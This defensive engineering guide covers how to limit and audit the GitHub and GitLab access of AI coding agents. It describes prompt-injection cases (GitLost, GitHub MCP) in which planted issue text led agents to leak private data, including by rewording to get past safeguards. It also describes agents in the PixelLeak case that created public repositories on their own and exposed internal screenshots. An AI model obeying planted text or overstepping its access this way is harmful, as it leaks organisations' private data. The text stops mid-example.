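5. The request names both its repositories and its permissions, since GitHub treats a missing list as a request for everything.
6. The task is still running and has renewals left.
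7. GitHub's response grants no more than the broker requested. If it grants more, the broker revokes the token instead of passing it on.

The broker should log each decision before it releases a token. If it can't complete a check, for instance because the task records are unavailable, it should not issue a token, because delaying an agent is a smaller problem than giving it an unchecked token.

Suppose planted text in the billing service's issues leads the agent to request write access to `notifications`, one of the 14 approved repositories outside its task. GitHub would issue the token, because the installation includes that repository. The broker refuses, because the task record lists only six other repositories, and it reports the request to the developer. If `notifications` also uses the library, she can add it to the task.

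## Checking the authority of the person who asks

An agent that uses a developer's account can do only what the developer can do. Giving the agent its own account removes that limit. GitHub checks an installation token against the App's permissions alone, so people may get the agent to do things they couldn't do themselves. Security engineers call a program that people can misuse this way a *confused deputy*.

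### A contractor asks for the library change

Suppose a contractor can read and write only two of the organisation's repositories, `orders` and `search`. He asks the agent to change the function in the shared library and update the five services. The App can write to all six repositories, so a broker that checks only the task would issue a token for all six. The agent would then push branches to four repositories that the contractor can't open.

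The teams that own those four repositories would probably catch a bad change in review. Reading is harder to control, because nobody reviews it. The contractor could ask the agent how `billing` calculates discounts and get an accurate answer based on code he can't access. He may not realise that the request is improper.

### Acting as itself or on behalf of a user

A GitHub App can also act on behalf of a person, using a *user access token*. The person must first authorise the App. According to GitHub, the App can then reach only what that person can reach, only with the App's own permissions, and only in accounts that have installed it. GitHub gives the example of an App with access to repositories A and B, whose user has access to B and C. The user token covers only B. If the App may write code there but the user may only read it, the token allows only reading. (Public repositories are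 an exception, because a user token can always read them.)

The contractor's user token would therefore cover `orders` and `search` and nothing else private.

| | App acting as itself | App acting on behalf of a user |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Installation token | User access token |
| Access | The App's, narrowed by the token request | What the App and the user can both do |
| Lifetime | One hour | Eight hours by default, with a refresh token that lasts six months |
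| Name on the change | The App's bot | The user, with the App's badge beside her picture |
| Unattended work | Needs no user | Needs a user who has already authorised the App |
| If a thief copies the token | The thief acts as the bot | The thief acts as the user |

Putting the user's name on a pull request also prevents her from approving it herself, because she counts as its author. If the bot had opened it, she could approve it.

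User tokens are poorly suited to unattended work. Each member of the organisation has to authorise the App separately, and if the agent runs on a machine without a browser, the user has 15 minutes to enter a code on GitHub's website, which is impractical for a job that starts at three in the morning. The App can store a refresh token and use it to get new user tokens, but the nightly job then depends on one person's account and fails if that person withdraws their authorisation.

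### The case against acting on behalf of a user

A user token limits the agent well when the contractor asks, but it can give the agent far too much access when a senior engineer asks. Suppose she can write to all 120 repositories. The App covers 20 of them, so her user token also covers 20, for eight hours. That is 160 repository-hours, compared with 6 for the task's installation token. If the organisation had installed the App on every repository, the figure would be 960.

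The App can limit a user token to a single repository when it requests the token. GitHub ignores that limit if the App or the user can't access the repository, so a wrong ID could leave the token with its full access. A separate GitHub API request exchanges a user token for one limited to chosen repositories and permissions. A broker can make this exchange and keep the wider token away from the agent, but it then has to store wide tokens for everyone who uses the agent.

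The agent may also gain privileges that nobody would have given the bot. If a branch rule exempts senior engineers from review, an agent acting for one of them is presumably exempt too.

An agent with a senior engineer's access may also reveal private code to people who lack that access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. Similarly, a senior engineer's agent could quote payroll code in a pull request that contractors can read. The paper notes that agents have no standard way to limit themselves to what everyone in a group is allowed to see.

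### Checking the requester in the broker

A broker can apply the requester's limits without giving the agent her token. It looks up her access to each repository in the task and then issues an ordinary installation token. For a task that writes code, the token's repositories are:

repositories in the task ∩ repositories in the installation ∩ repositories the requester may write to

For the senior engineer this gives six repositories, and for the contractor two. The check takes four steps:

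1. The broker gets the requester's identity from the system that received the request, such as the company's chat service. It shouldn't accept a name from the agent, because planted text could make the agent name somebody else.
2. It finds the GitHub account that belongs to that person.
3. It asks GitHub what access the account has to each repository.
4. It compares the answers with what the task needs.

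The contractor fails the check on four repositories. The broker could still issue a token for `orders` and `search`, but those services would then call a version of the function that the library doesn't have yet. The broker should refuse the whole task and let somebody with access to all six repositories request it. The refusal shouldn't list the repositories he can't see, since their names may be confidential.

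The organisation has to build and maintain this check, and the second step, matching a chat name to a GitHub account, is easy to get wrong. A wrong match gives one person another's authority. If each user authorises the App, the broker doesn't need to match names. It can then use the user's token to list the repositories she can reach and check her level of access, and give the agent only an installation token.

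The lookups also use API requests. Six requests are negligible, but a migration across 2,000 repositories would need about 2,000, or 40% of an hourly limit of 5,000.

The broker checks the requester's access only when it issues a token. If the organisation removes her access ten minutes later, the agent can keep working for another 50 minutes. The change should take effect much sooner with a user token, because GitHub applies the user's permissions to each request made with one. A broker can reduce the delay by revoking the task's token when it learns of the change.

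Some companies encourage staff to propose changes to code they can't write to. At those companies, read access might be enough to ask the agent for a pull request. Each repository's owners should decide whether to require read or write access. The contractor would fail either test on the other four repositories.

The check also doesn't establish who wrote the instructions. If the senior engineer assigns the agent an issue that an outsider wrote, the broker issues the token because she has access to all six repositories. The agent can then act on the outsider's text with her authority, though she may have read only the issue's title.

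A scheduled job has no requester whose access the broker could check. The organisation can give the job its own list of repositories and let only people with write access to all of them change the job's instructions. Otherwise, the contractor could add his request to the nightly job and have the agent carry it out with the job's authority.

### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab performs a similar check itself. In January 2025, GitLab (2025) introduced *composite identity*, which links an agent's service account to the person instructing the agent. The token belongs to the service account and also contains the person's user ID. A request succeeds only if both the service account and the person have access.

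GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that an agent is limited to the stricter of the user's role and the service account's role. The service account has the Developer role, so an agent has only a Developer's permissions even when the user has the more powerful Maintainer role. The agent can work in every project that both the user and the service account can access, even if the user has never run it there. If the organisation adds the service account to 20 projects, an agent working for a senior engineer with access to all of them can reach all 20.

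| Credential | Repositories for the contractor | Repositories for the senior engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Installation token for the task, requester not checked | 6 | 6 |
| GitHub user token without further limits | 2 | 20 |
| GitLab composite identity | 2 | 20 |
| Installation token for the task, requester checked | 2, or none if the broker refuses partial tasks | 6 |

Only the last of these keeps the agent within both the requester's limits and the task's. On GitLab, an organisation can get closer to that result by using several service accounts, each a member of only a few projects.

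Composite identity doesn't cover GitLab's agent chat on the website and in code editors, or scheduled automations. A scheduled automation runs as a dedicated service account, and that account's role is the only limit on what it can do. GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity* describes a change that lets a service account act alone when other system events trigger an agent. The account must be active and a member of the project, and it can't be one that covers the whole GitLab instance.

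GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a separate guide for developers, says that the feature requires a Premium or Ultimate licence, and that an organisation building its own integration has to configure two of the settings through code because the website doesn't offer them. According to a planning page, GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform*, a service account set up this way can't be used as an ordinary one.

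GitLab makes the human user the author of the merge request, even though the service account opens it. By default, authors can't approve their own merge requests, so a developer can't approve changes she asked the agent to make. When the agent pushes commits for her, Git records the agent as the author and her as the *committer*, a second name stored with each commit. A project can also stop committers from approving, but that setting is off by default.

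### How agent apps ask for authorisation

In June 2026, GitHub introduced *agent apps*, GitHub Apps through which other companies offer their agents. Once an organisation installs one and an administrator enables it, people can assign it an issue, mention it in a pull request comment, or prompt it directly. GitHub planned to let anyone build agent apps later, including for internal use.

According to GitHub, each user must authorise an agent app before its agent first runs for them, which lets the app act on their behalf. If the organisation belongs to an enterprise account, an enterprise administrator must also turn on a policy for agent apps. GitHub still describes agent apps as a public preview.

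The user gives this authorisation once, when she first uses the app, so she doesn't choose the six repositories that today's change needs. An organisation can test the limits by signing in with an account that has little access and asking the agent to change a repository that the account can't write to. It should also ask the agent about private code that the account can't read, since an agent that refuses to push might still answer questions about that code.

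### Delegation in the standards

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It extends OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in and allow access" screens, to cover acting on another's behalf, and it distinguishes *impersonation* from *delegation*. With impersonation, the agent's token identifies only the user, so the service that receives it can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the token identifies both.

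A delegation token in JWT format names the user in the `sub` field, short for subject, and the agent in the `act` field, short for actor. If the library agent hands the billing work to another agent, the relevant part of the new token could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "developer@example.org",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "library-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. Another field, `may_act`, can specify in advance who may act for the user.

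Earlier agents are listed for information. The standard requires services to ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request, so listing them doesn't narrow what the billing agent may do. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first doesn't necessarily cancel the second.

The request for a GitHub installation token has no field for a requester, so an organisation can't put these names into the token it sends to GitHub. It can use the format in its own systems, for instance to tell the broker which developer made the request and which agent is working for her.

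South recommends delegation over impersonation and suggests a token that names both the user and the agent. The paper finds that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent operates inside one organisation while its user waits, but less well when agents run for days, serve several people at once, or work across organisations. The library change mostly falls under the first case.

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace authority back to a person. The first reason they give is that no widely used token format carries a chain that services can verify. The second is that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so they can't automatically detect when one agent has given another too many.

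Several people have submitted drafts to the IETF to fill these gaps, but the IETF does not endorse drafts submitted by individuals. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a consistent way to use the `act` field for agents. This version appeared in April and was due to expire on 1 November. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the list of actors from one exchange to the next. It appeared in June and expires on 17 December unless it is renewed. A third draft, AIMS, had only a placeholder for its security section when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April.

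NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for advice in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* on handling "on behalf of" access and linking an agent's identity with a person's. They listed software development as a possible test case. The announcement of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, said the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses and described the demonstration project as still planned. NIST has published a summary of the comments but no practical guide, so for now organisations have to design their own checks of a requester's authority.

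### When one agent hands work to another

The library agent may divide its work among *sub-agents*, one for each repository. Giving each of them the six-repository token is simplest, but text planted in the `search` service's issues could then lead the search sub-agent to change `billing`. If each sub-agent's token covers only its own repository, the same text can affect only `search`.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the access passed along it. A log could correctly name the developer, the library agent and the search sub-agent even if the sub-agent held a token for all six repositories. Somebody has to reduce the access at each hand-over.

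The holder of a GitHub installation token can't narrow it, so the program that starts the sub-agents has to request new tokens from the broker. The broker should allow a sub-agent only repositories and permissions that its parent has, and should keep applying the original requester's limits. A sub-agent's token issued at 10:50 works until 11:50, even if the parent's token expires at 11:00, so the broker has to revoke it earlier if the sub-agent shouldn't outlast its parent.

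*AGENTCAP* (2026), a proposal from November, applies similar rules to its own tokens. It rejects any hand-over that would widen access and limits how many times agents can pass authority on. Whenever an agent presents a token, the system checks every hand-over back to the first, including whether anyone has revoked it, without relying on earlier checks.

Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent narrow its own token without contacting the issuer. This is faster, but South considers revocation largely unsolved for such tokens, because the issuer may not know which narrower copies exist. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model may help choose the permissions for a task, and Macaroons prevent later agents from expanding them. If the model chooses poorly, the first agent can still receive too many permissions.

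Information about the task can also get lost between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a coordinating agent summarises the user's request and passes only part of it to a sub-agent, which then acts with a credential that doesn't identify the user. In early proposals, each hand-over should preserve the delegation chain and narrow the access, but the survey presents this as a design intuition shared by a few sources, not a settled consensus.

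A complete chain of identities can't establish that every agent did what it was told. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) considers a chain that starts with a person, in which investigators can check some agents by replaying their work. If they can't check one agent, replaying the next shows only that it handled its input faithfully, not whether that input was right. Suppose the library agent can't be replayed and tells the billing sub-agent to remove a security check. The sub-agent could pass every test of its own work while carrying out an instruction the developer never gave.

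This result is about the agents' behavior, not their token permissions. A sub-agent with a token only for `billing` can't write to `search`, even if its parent tells it to.

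## Limiting the harm a valid token can do

A broker can check every request correctly and still issue a token to an agent that does harm with it. The library agent's token covers the library and five services because the task needs all six. An agent deceived by planted text can put a harmful change in any of the six, or copy private code to a place where more people can read it. It can also do similar damage without an attacker if it misjudges its task. GitHub can't detect either problem from the token, because the token is genuine and within its limits.

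### Two agents that published private data

*GitLost*, Levi's July 2026 report for Noma Security, showed how an agent could publish private files without exceeding its permissions. The agent ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as automated jobs. When someone assigned an issue, the agent read the issue's text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

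Levi filed an issue in a public repository that looked like a colleague's request. The agent followed the instructions in it, fetched a file from a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but a small change in wording got past them.

The test took place in Noma's own repositories and disclosed only README files. An organisation is exposed if it lets a workflow read private repositories and reply in public ones. It has to grant that access deliberately, because the built-in workflow token covers only one repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* reasonably blames both the workflow's excessive access and the failed safeguard.

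According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, no code fix exists. Noma suggested a warning in the documentation, which GitHub hadn't added when the article appeared. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma's advice includes restricting agents' permissions and limiting what they can post publicly.

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* reported a similar finding about GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents use GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. In a demonstration, a user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the issues in a public repository. One issue contained planted instructions, and the agent copied private information, including the user's salary, into a public pull request. The server could access that information because it used the user's own account,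 as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out.

Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server, because every tool had worked as intended. It recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need and allowing only one repository per session. It also sells software that enforces such rules. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, akhilesharora found no response from GitHub.

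### Private code, outsiders' text and public writing

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Parkinson and colleagues' rule against this combination would have prevented both leaks.

Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session is safer still, but it works poorly for the library change. The agent would need six sessions, and it couldn't look up the function in the library while working on `billing`. If all six repositories are private and only employees can file issues there, one session for all six is a reasonable compromise. The agent may still read text written by outsiders, such as a third-party package's manual, but it can't write anywhere public.

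This is true only if the organisation also restricts the agent's internet access, because an agent that can contact any website can send code there without using GitHub.

### The screenshots that agents posted

In September 2026, the security company Glow described a leak that involved no attacker. According to Glow's *PixelLeak*, coding agents working for developers at more than 300 organisations had published more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 GitHub repositories. Some of the images showed customers' billing records or unreleased features.

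The developers had asked for before-and-after screenshots of their changes. People could attach images to a pull request in a browser, but GitHub's command-line program, which agents use, could not. Some agents put the images in a public repository instead. When Glow reproduced the problem with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model, the agent reasoned that reviewers wouldn't see images stored in a private repository, so it created a public one.

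Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that in 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. At one manufacturer, the agent ran on an employee's laptop and used the employee's personal account. The company's security team missed the leak because it was outside the company's GitHub organisation.

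Glow doesn't say which credentials the agents used. But creating a repository under a person's username requires that person's authority, so the agents were probably using the developers' own logins or tokens. An installation token for six of the organisation's repositories can't create a repository in a developer's personal account, but using one would have helped only if the agent had no access to the developer's login.

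Developers started some of these cases. In about a third of the affected organisations, they were running gitshot, a tool that publishes screenshots for code review. In some large organisations, though, the agent found the tool and used it. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the public workaround as a reusable instruction within a week and uploaded over a thousand images and recordings. All these counts come from Glow, which sells controls for AI agents.

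GitHub's command-line program has been able to attach images since 1 September, according to Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an AI-written article that quotes GitHub's announcement. Agents with the old instruction may keep using public repositories until somebody deletes that instruction. An organisation that blocks a workaround should also give the agent an approved way to do the job, or the agent may find another.

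### Separate tokens for public and private repositories

Suppose `search` is public and the other five repositories are private. The broker can issue one token for `search` and another for the five, for use in separate sessions. The session that reads outsiders' issues in `search` then has no access to private code.

The token for the five private repositories stops the agent from writing to a public repository, but the agent can still read outsiders' text there because anyone can read a public repository. The two sessions shouldn't pass each other notes, since an agent that has read private code could include some of it in a summary for the public session. The developer can instead write a short description of the change for both.

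### Rules that confine the agent to its own branches

Both tokens still allow the agent to write to any branch of the repositories they cover. On GitHub, an administrator can narrow this with a *ruleset*, a set of rules for all branches whose names match a pattern. A ruleset applies to everyone except the people, teams and Apps on its bypass list, so an administrator can't aim one at the agent alone. But two rulesets together have that effect:

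| Ruleset | Branches | Rules | Bypass list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's area | All except those that start with `agent/` | No creating, updating or deleting | Developers' teams and any other automation that needs it, but not the agent's App |
| Main branch | The main branch | A pull request, human approval and passing tests before a merge | Nobody |

GitHub applies both rulesets where they overlap. Developers can bypass the first, but they must still satisfy the second when they merge. The agent can push only to branches such as `agent/task-381`. It can't merge even an approved change, because merging would update the main branch.

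Tags, which mark released versions, need their own ruleset. Otherwise an agent with write access to Contents could tag its own work as a new release. The rules also don't separate agents that share an App, so one could overwrite another's branch if its token covers the same repository. After setting up the rules, the administrator should test them by trying to push to the main branch of a test repository with an agent's token.

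### Who may approve the agent's work

On GitHub, the developer who requested a change can approve the bot's pull request, so one person can get a change into the main branch without another person reading it. GitLab prevents this by default.

Requiring two approvals guarantees that somebody besides the requester has reviewed the change, but it doubles the reviews for changes that people write themselves. A more precise solution is a required check that looks up the requester in the broker's task record and fails until somebody else approves. The rule should accept that check's result only from the App that runs it, so the agent can't report a pass itself.

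An agent can also push different code to a branch after a colleague has approved the change. If the approval comes 20 minutes after a one-hour token is issued, the token still works for another 40. GitHub has a rule that cancels existing approvals when new commits arrive, so the new code would need its own approval.

An App with write access to pull requests can also submit reviews, so a reviewing agent could approve what a coding agent wrote. Requiring approval from a *code owner*, a person or team responsible for particular files, keeps a human involved.

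### No exemption for the App

Teams sometimes put an App on a bypass list so that it can, for example, update a version number without waiting for review. The exemption applies to the App as a whole, so every agent that uses the App gets it in each repository its token covers, including an agent following planted instructions. A job that needs an exemption should have its own App, installed only where the job runs.

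### Workflow files and the scripts they run

In private repositories, a ruleset can reject any push that changes workflow files, even if somebody later grants the agent the Workflows permission. The scripts that automated jobs run, such as tests, are harder to protect because the agent may have a good reason to edit them. Code owners can review such changes before a merge, but the tests usually run before that review.

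Since 11 June 2026, tests on a pull request from GitHub's built-in Actions bot can run once somebody with write access approves them, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Previously, they didn't run at all. An organisation's own GitHub App can start tests without this approval, so an altered script may run before anyone has read it. Jobs that test the agent's branches therefore shouldn't have production passwords or a workflow token with write access.

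### A separate step that writes

The agent doesn't need write access at all if another program makes the changes for it. GitHub Agentic Workflows has this design, which GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes. A team writes its instructions in a text file, and GitHub's tool converts them into a workflow with separate stages:

1. The agent runs in a container and can read from GitHub but not write to it. A firewall limits the websites it can contact.
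2. When the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, it submits a request, which the system stores.
3. After the agent has finished, a job looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code in its output, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*.
4. Fixed checks reject any kind of action that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, and enforce limits such as three pull requests per run. They also remove unwanted content, such as web addresses.
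5. Separate jobs with write permission carry out the remaining requests.

GitHub concludes that even a fully compromised agent can't directly change a repository, but the agent still writes the content that later jobs publish. In GitLost, the workflow's author had allowed comments, and an ordinary README file contains nothing that a search for passwords or malicious code would find. To stop that leak, a check would have to detect that text from a private repository was going to a public one. In March 2026, GitHub said it planned controls based on whether a repository is public and on the role of the person who wrote the text.

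Until June 2026, a workflow that used GitHub's Copilot needed a stored personal access token to call the language model. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced on 11 June that workflows could use the built-in workflow token instead, which removes one long-lived secret from each of them. The organisation pays for the usage, so spending limits set for individual users no longer apply to it.

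The library change still needs another credential, which an organisation can provide by configuring a GitHub App. GitHub creates one token for the agent's reading tools and another for the jobs that write, and revokes the reading token when the workflow ends. If the settings name no repositories, the token covers only the current one, a safer default than the GitHub API's. An author who had limited pull requests to three would have to raise the limit to six. The standard setup stores the signing key as a workflow secret, so the risks of that design remain.

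An organisation can build a simpler version itself. The agent produces a file of proposed changes for each repository, and a small program with the write token checks them before it pushes. The program can reject changes that touch a repository outside the task, modify a protected path, or contain far more lines than the task should need. These checks should be ordinary code, because planted text that deceives the agent could also deceive a language model doing the checking.

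### When the fourth pull request fails

Suppose the writing program has pushed six branches and opened pull requests in `shared-library`, `accounts` and `billing`, but opening the next pull request, in `orders`, fails. Git hosts handle each repository separately and offer no *transaction* across repositories, an operation that either completes everywhere or changes nothing. The program therefore has to deal with the half-finished change itself.

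Before trying again, the program should check whether the pull request exists, because the host may have created it and lost the connection before replying. The website may also be misleading, as it was on 27 April 2026, when pull requests and issues disappeared from GitHub's web pages, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. If all six branches are called `agent/task-381`, the program can search for a pull request from that branch.

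The program should also record the state of each repository somewhere the agent can't edit. If the pull request in `orders` is missing, the program can retry a few times and meanwhile open the ones in `search` and `shipping`. If GitHub keeps rejecting the request, a person should decide what to do. Abandoning the change at this stage only means closing five pull requests and deleting six branches.

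It becomes much harder once somebody has merged part of the change. The program can open all six as drafts, which GitHub won't merge, and mark them ready only when all six exist and pass their tests. But people will still merge them one at a time. Six pull requests have 64 possible combinations of merged and unmerged. If the new library breaks the old services and the new services need the new library, only two combinations work: all merged or none. (Services that each stay on a fixed version of the library until they upgrade are safer.)

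A better plan is for the library to support both the old and new functions for a while. Then 33 of the 64 combinations work: the one where nothing is merged, and the 32 where the library is merged with any selection of the five services. Reviewers only have to merge the library first. If the `orders` team takes another week, its service keeps using the old function. Once all five services have changed, a seventh pull request removes the old function.

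If somebody has already merged an incompatible part, the agent shouldn't revert it alone, because a revert is another change to the main branch and needs the same review.

### What review misses at high volume

Vazquez-Elsayed argues in *GitHub Dropped PAT Auth for Agents* that the check before a merge is now the only mandatory one between an agent's output and the main branch. Few teams have enough reviewers to check every merge. At Spotify's rate of about 100 merged pull requests a day, reviewing each for ten minutes would take nearly 17 hours a day.

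Even good reviewers miss some harmful pull requests. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the agents' pull requests is harmful and that reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. At 36,500 pull requests a year, three or four harmful ones would still get through. The real rates are unknown, and reviewers probably catch fewer when they are tired, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did late in their sessions. Teams can reserve careful reading for sensitive files, such as those that handle passwords or payments, and rely more on tests elsewhere. They can also limit how many pull requests an agent may have open at once.

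Some harm happens before anyone reviews the code. A comment or pull request description is visible as soon as the agent posts it, so rejecting the change doesn't undo a leak. Secret scanners can miss secrets in images because they read only text.

Changes across several repositories can also be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. The library's pull request might remove a permission check because each service does its own, while the pull request in `billing` removes that service's check because the library has one. Each looks reasonable to a reviewer who sees only that repository. At least one person should therefore read all six changes together, and each pull request's description should link to the other five.

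## Recording which agent acted and for whom

Suppose one of the six pull requests contains a bad change, reviewers miss it, and a team notices the problem three days after the merge. The organisation needs to know which agent made the change, who asked for the work, and what else the agent changed. The commit alone isn't enough to establish this, so the investigator also needs the host's audit log and a few records that the organisation has to keep itself.

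### Five names on one change

| Name | Where it appears | Who sets it | What GitHub checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The commit | The machine that makes the commit | Nothing, unless the commit has a signature |
| Committer | The commit | The machine that makes the commit | Nothing, unless the commit has a signature |
| Signer | The commit's signature | Whoever holds the key that made it | Whether the signature matches a public key it trusts |
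| Account that pushed | The audit log | GitHub | The credential |
| Requester | The task record, and sometimes the commit message | The system that took the request | Nothing, unless the agent is one that GitHub runs |

Git records the author, who wrote the change, separately from the committer, who created the commit, because developers sometimes apply each other's work. Both fields are free text, so the attackers who compromised Trivy in March could forge commit details.

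An agent's name on a commit is as easy to forge as a person's. In *Copilot commit signing* (2025), a developer let GitHub's Copilot agent work on an issue, copied its name and email address from the result, and used them on a new commit. GitHub displayed that commit as Copilot's. It lacked the green Verified badge, but in June 2025 so did Copilot's real commits. Copilot now signs all its commits, so a missing badge is a good reason to suspect forgery.

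A signature is better evidence than a name, though it identifies a key and not a person. If a developer's laptop signs every commit automatically, it will also sign the commits an agent makes there. (The key that signs commits is separate from the App's signing key.)

GitHub checks a signature when the commit arrives and stores a permanent record of the result, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. It doesn't check again if somebody later revokes the key, so a commit signed with a stolen key stays marked Verified. The record's `verified_at` field gives the time of the check, which an investigator can compare with the date of the theft.

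By default, GitHub shows no badge on an unsigned commit, and a missing badge is easy to overlook. If a developer turns on *vigilant mode*, GitHub marks unsigned commits that carry her name as Unverified. This helps expose an agent that has picked up her name from a laptop's settings.

### An App's name in a commit

A GitHub App's bot has a name that ends in `[bot]` and a no-reply email address. *Getting the commit author details for a GitHub App account* (2023) gives a real example from Renovate, a bot that updates outside packages:

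```
Author: renovate[bot] <29139614+renovate[bot]@users.noreply.github.com>
```

The number is the ID of the bot's user account, which GitHub creates along with the App. It is easy to confuse with the App ID, which goes into the signed statement. A program can look up the number by requesting `/users/renovate[bot]` from GitHub's API. GitHub's token tool for automated jobs returns the App's short name so that a workflow can make this request, as GitHub's *feat(outputs): app-slug and installation-id* (2024) explains.

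When an agent uses ordinary Git commands, emlautarom1's *Isolated agent identities for Git and GitHub* puts the agent's name and email address in four environment variables, two for the author and two for the committer. This makes commits easier to read, but the name, like any Git author name, doesn't prove who made them.

### When an App's commits are Verified

GitHub marks a bot's commit as Verified only if the program creates it through GitHub's API, authenticates as the App, and includes no custom author, committer or signature. GitHub then signs the commit without further setup, as Hutchings announced in *Commit signing is now enabled for all bots by default*.

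A commit that the agent makes on its own machine and pushes with Git doesn't qualify. Its author is already set, it is normally unsigned, and nobody can sign in as the bot to register a public key. If a repository accepts only signed commits, GitHub will refuse the push.

The API therefore seems the better route, particularly if a separate program writes the agent's changes. However, according to GitHub's *Exporting audit log activity for your enterprise*, exports of Git events leave out anything that began in a web browser or through the API. So a commit that gets the badge may have no matching push in the exported log. The program that writes the commits should record each commit's ID and task.

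That program can name the requester in the commit message without losing the badge, which depends only on the author, committer and signature fields. If it lists the requester as the author, the commit loses the badge. In a public repository, a task number is better than an employee's name and email address.

A badge can also disappear when a pull request is merged. When a reviewer chooses "Rebase and merge", GitHub adds altered copies of the commits to the main branch without verifying them. The copies also have new IDs, so an investigator who starts from the main branch should look for the original commits in the pull request.

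### The audit-log fields

GitHub's audit log records each action as an event. The table gives the event fields that help identify an agent. The last column shows whether GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists the field for `git.push`, the event for a push.

| Field | Meaning | Listed for a push |
|---|---|---|
| `actor` | The account that performed the action | Yes |
| `action` | A category and an operation, such as `pull_request.create` | Yes |
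| `user` | Usually the person the action affected; for GitHub's agent events, the person who started the work | Yes |
| `actor_is_bot` | Whether the actor is a bot account | No |
| `actor_is_agent` | Whether the actor is an AI agent | No |
| `agent_session_id` | The agent session that produced the event | No |
| `programmatic_access_type` | The kind of credential | Yes |
| `hashed_token` | A SHA-256 hash of the token | Yes |
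| `token_id` | GitHub's own identifier for the token | Yes |

The `user` field is the easiest to misread because GitHub's documentation gives it two meanings. *What are audit logs?* distinguishes the actor, who performed an action, from the user it affected. If an App adds a developer to a team, for example, the App's bot is the actor and the developer is the user. But *Audit log events for agents* defines `user` as the person who initiated the event. Anyone who applies the second definition to every event could conclude that the developer initiated her own addition to the team.

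The fields listed for pushes include none of the three that would mark a push as the work of a bot or an agent. An investigator therefore has to rely on the actor's name and the credential for pushes, which are the most important event in this example.

A *hash* is a short value computed from a longer one. The same token always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the token, so logging the hash identifies a credential without revealing it. The hash is more useful than `token_id` to an organisation that issues its own tokens, because GitHub's response to a token request doesn't include an ID, but anyone who has the token can compute its hash.

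### What GitHub records for Copilot

Each commit by Copilot's cloud agent lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. Since March 2026, the commit message has also included an `Agent-Logs-Url` line with a permanent link to the session log. A reviewer who wonders why Copilot deleted a test can follow the link and read what happened before the deletion.

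The co-author and the link are ordinary text in the commit message, so a forger could add them to any commit. A signature covers the whole commit, including the message, so both lines are much more trustworthy on a Verified commit than on an unsigned one.

An enterprise owner can search the audit log for `actor:Copilot` to find the agent's actions from the last 180 days. These events have `actor_is_agent` set to true and record the requester in `user`. If an event came from a session, `agent_session_id` identifies the session. A separate page lists the sessions, and since March owners have been able to filter it by repository, status and the user who started the session, according to GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026).

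### What GitHub records for an organisation's own App

GitHub records much less about an App that the organisation builds. The log shows the App's bot as the actor and includes data about its token. GitHub has no record of which employee asked for the task, and it has no session log to link to, because the agent runs elsewhere.

It is less clear whether the agent fields appear. GitHub lists `actor_is_agent` for many ordinary events, such as creating a webhook or adding repositories to an installation, so the field isn't confined to Copilot's events. But GitHub's guide to agent events describes only how to find Copilot's activity. It doesn't explain how GitHub would recognise an agent behind somebody's own App, and to GitHub an App run by a language model looks much like one run by a script.

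An administrator can check which of the fields are there by having the App open a pull request in a test repository and looking up the event. Until she has done this, she should base alerts on the bot's name, which is safer than relying on `actor_is_agent`.

GitHub's usage statistics have a similar gap. They now count the work of each outside company's agent separately, but they omit agents GitHub can't identify, according to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity*. A team therefore can't rely on them for a complete list of the organisation's agents.

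### Matching tokens to tasks

The token broker can supply the missing names, because it knows the task and the requester when it issues the token. Before it hands the token over, it computes the hash and writes an entry like this one to its own log:

```
{
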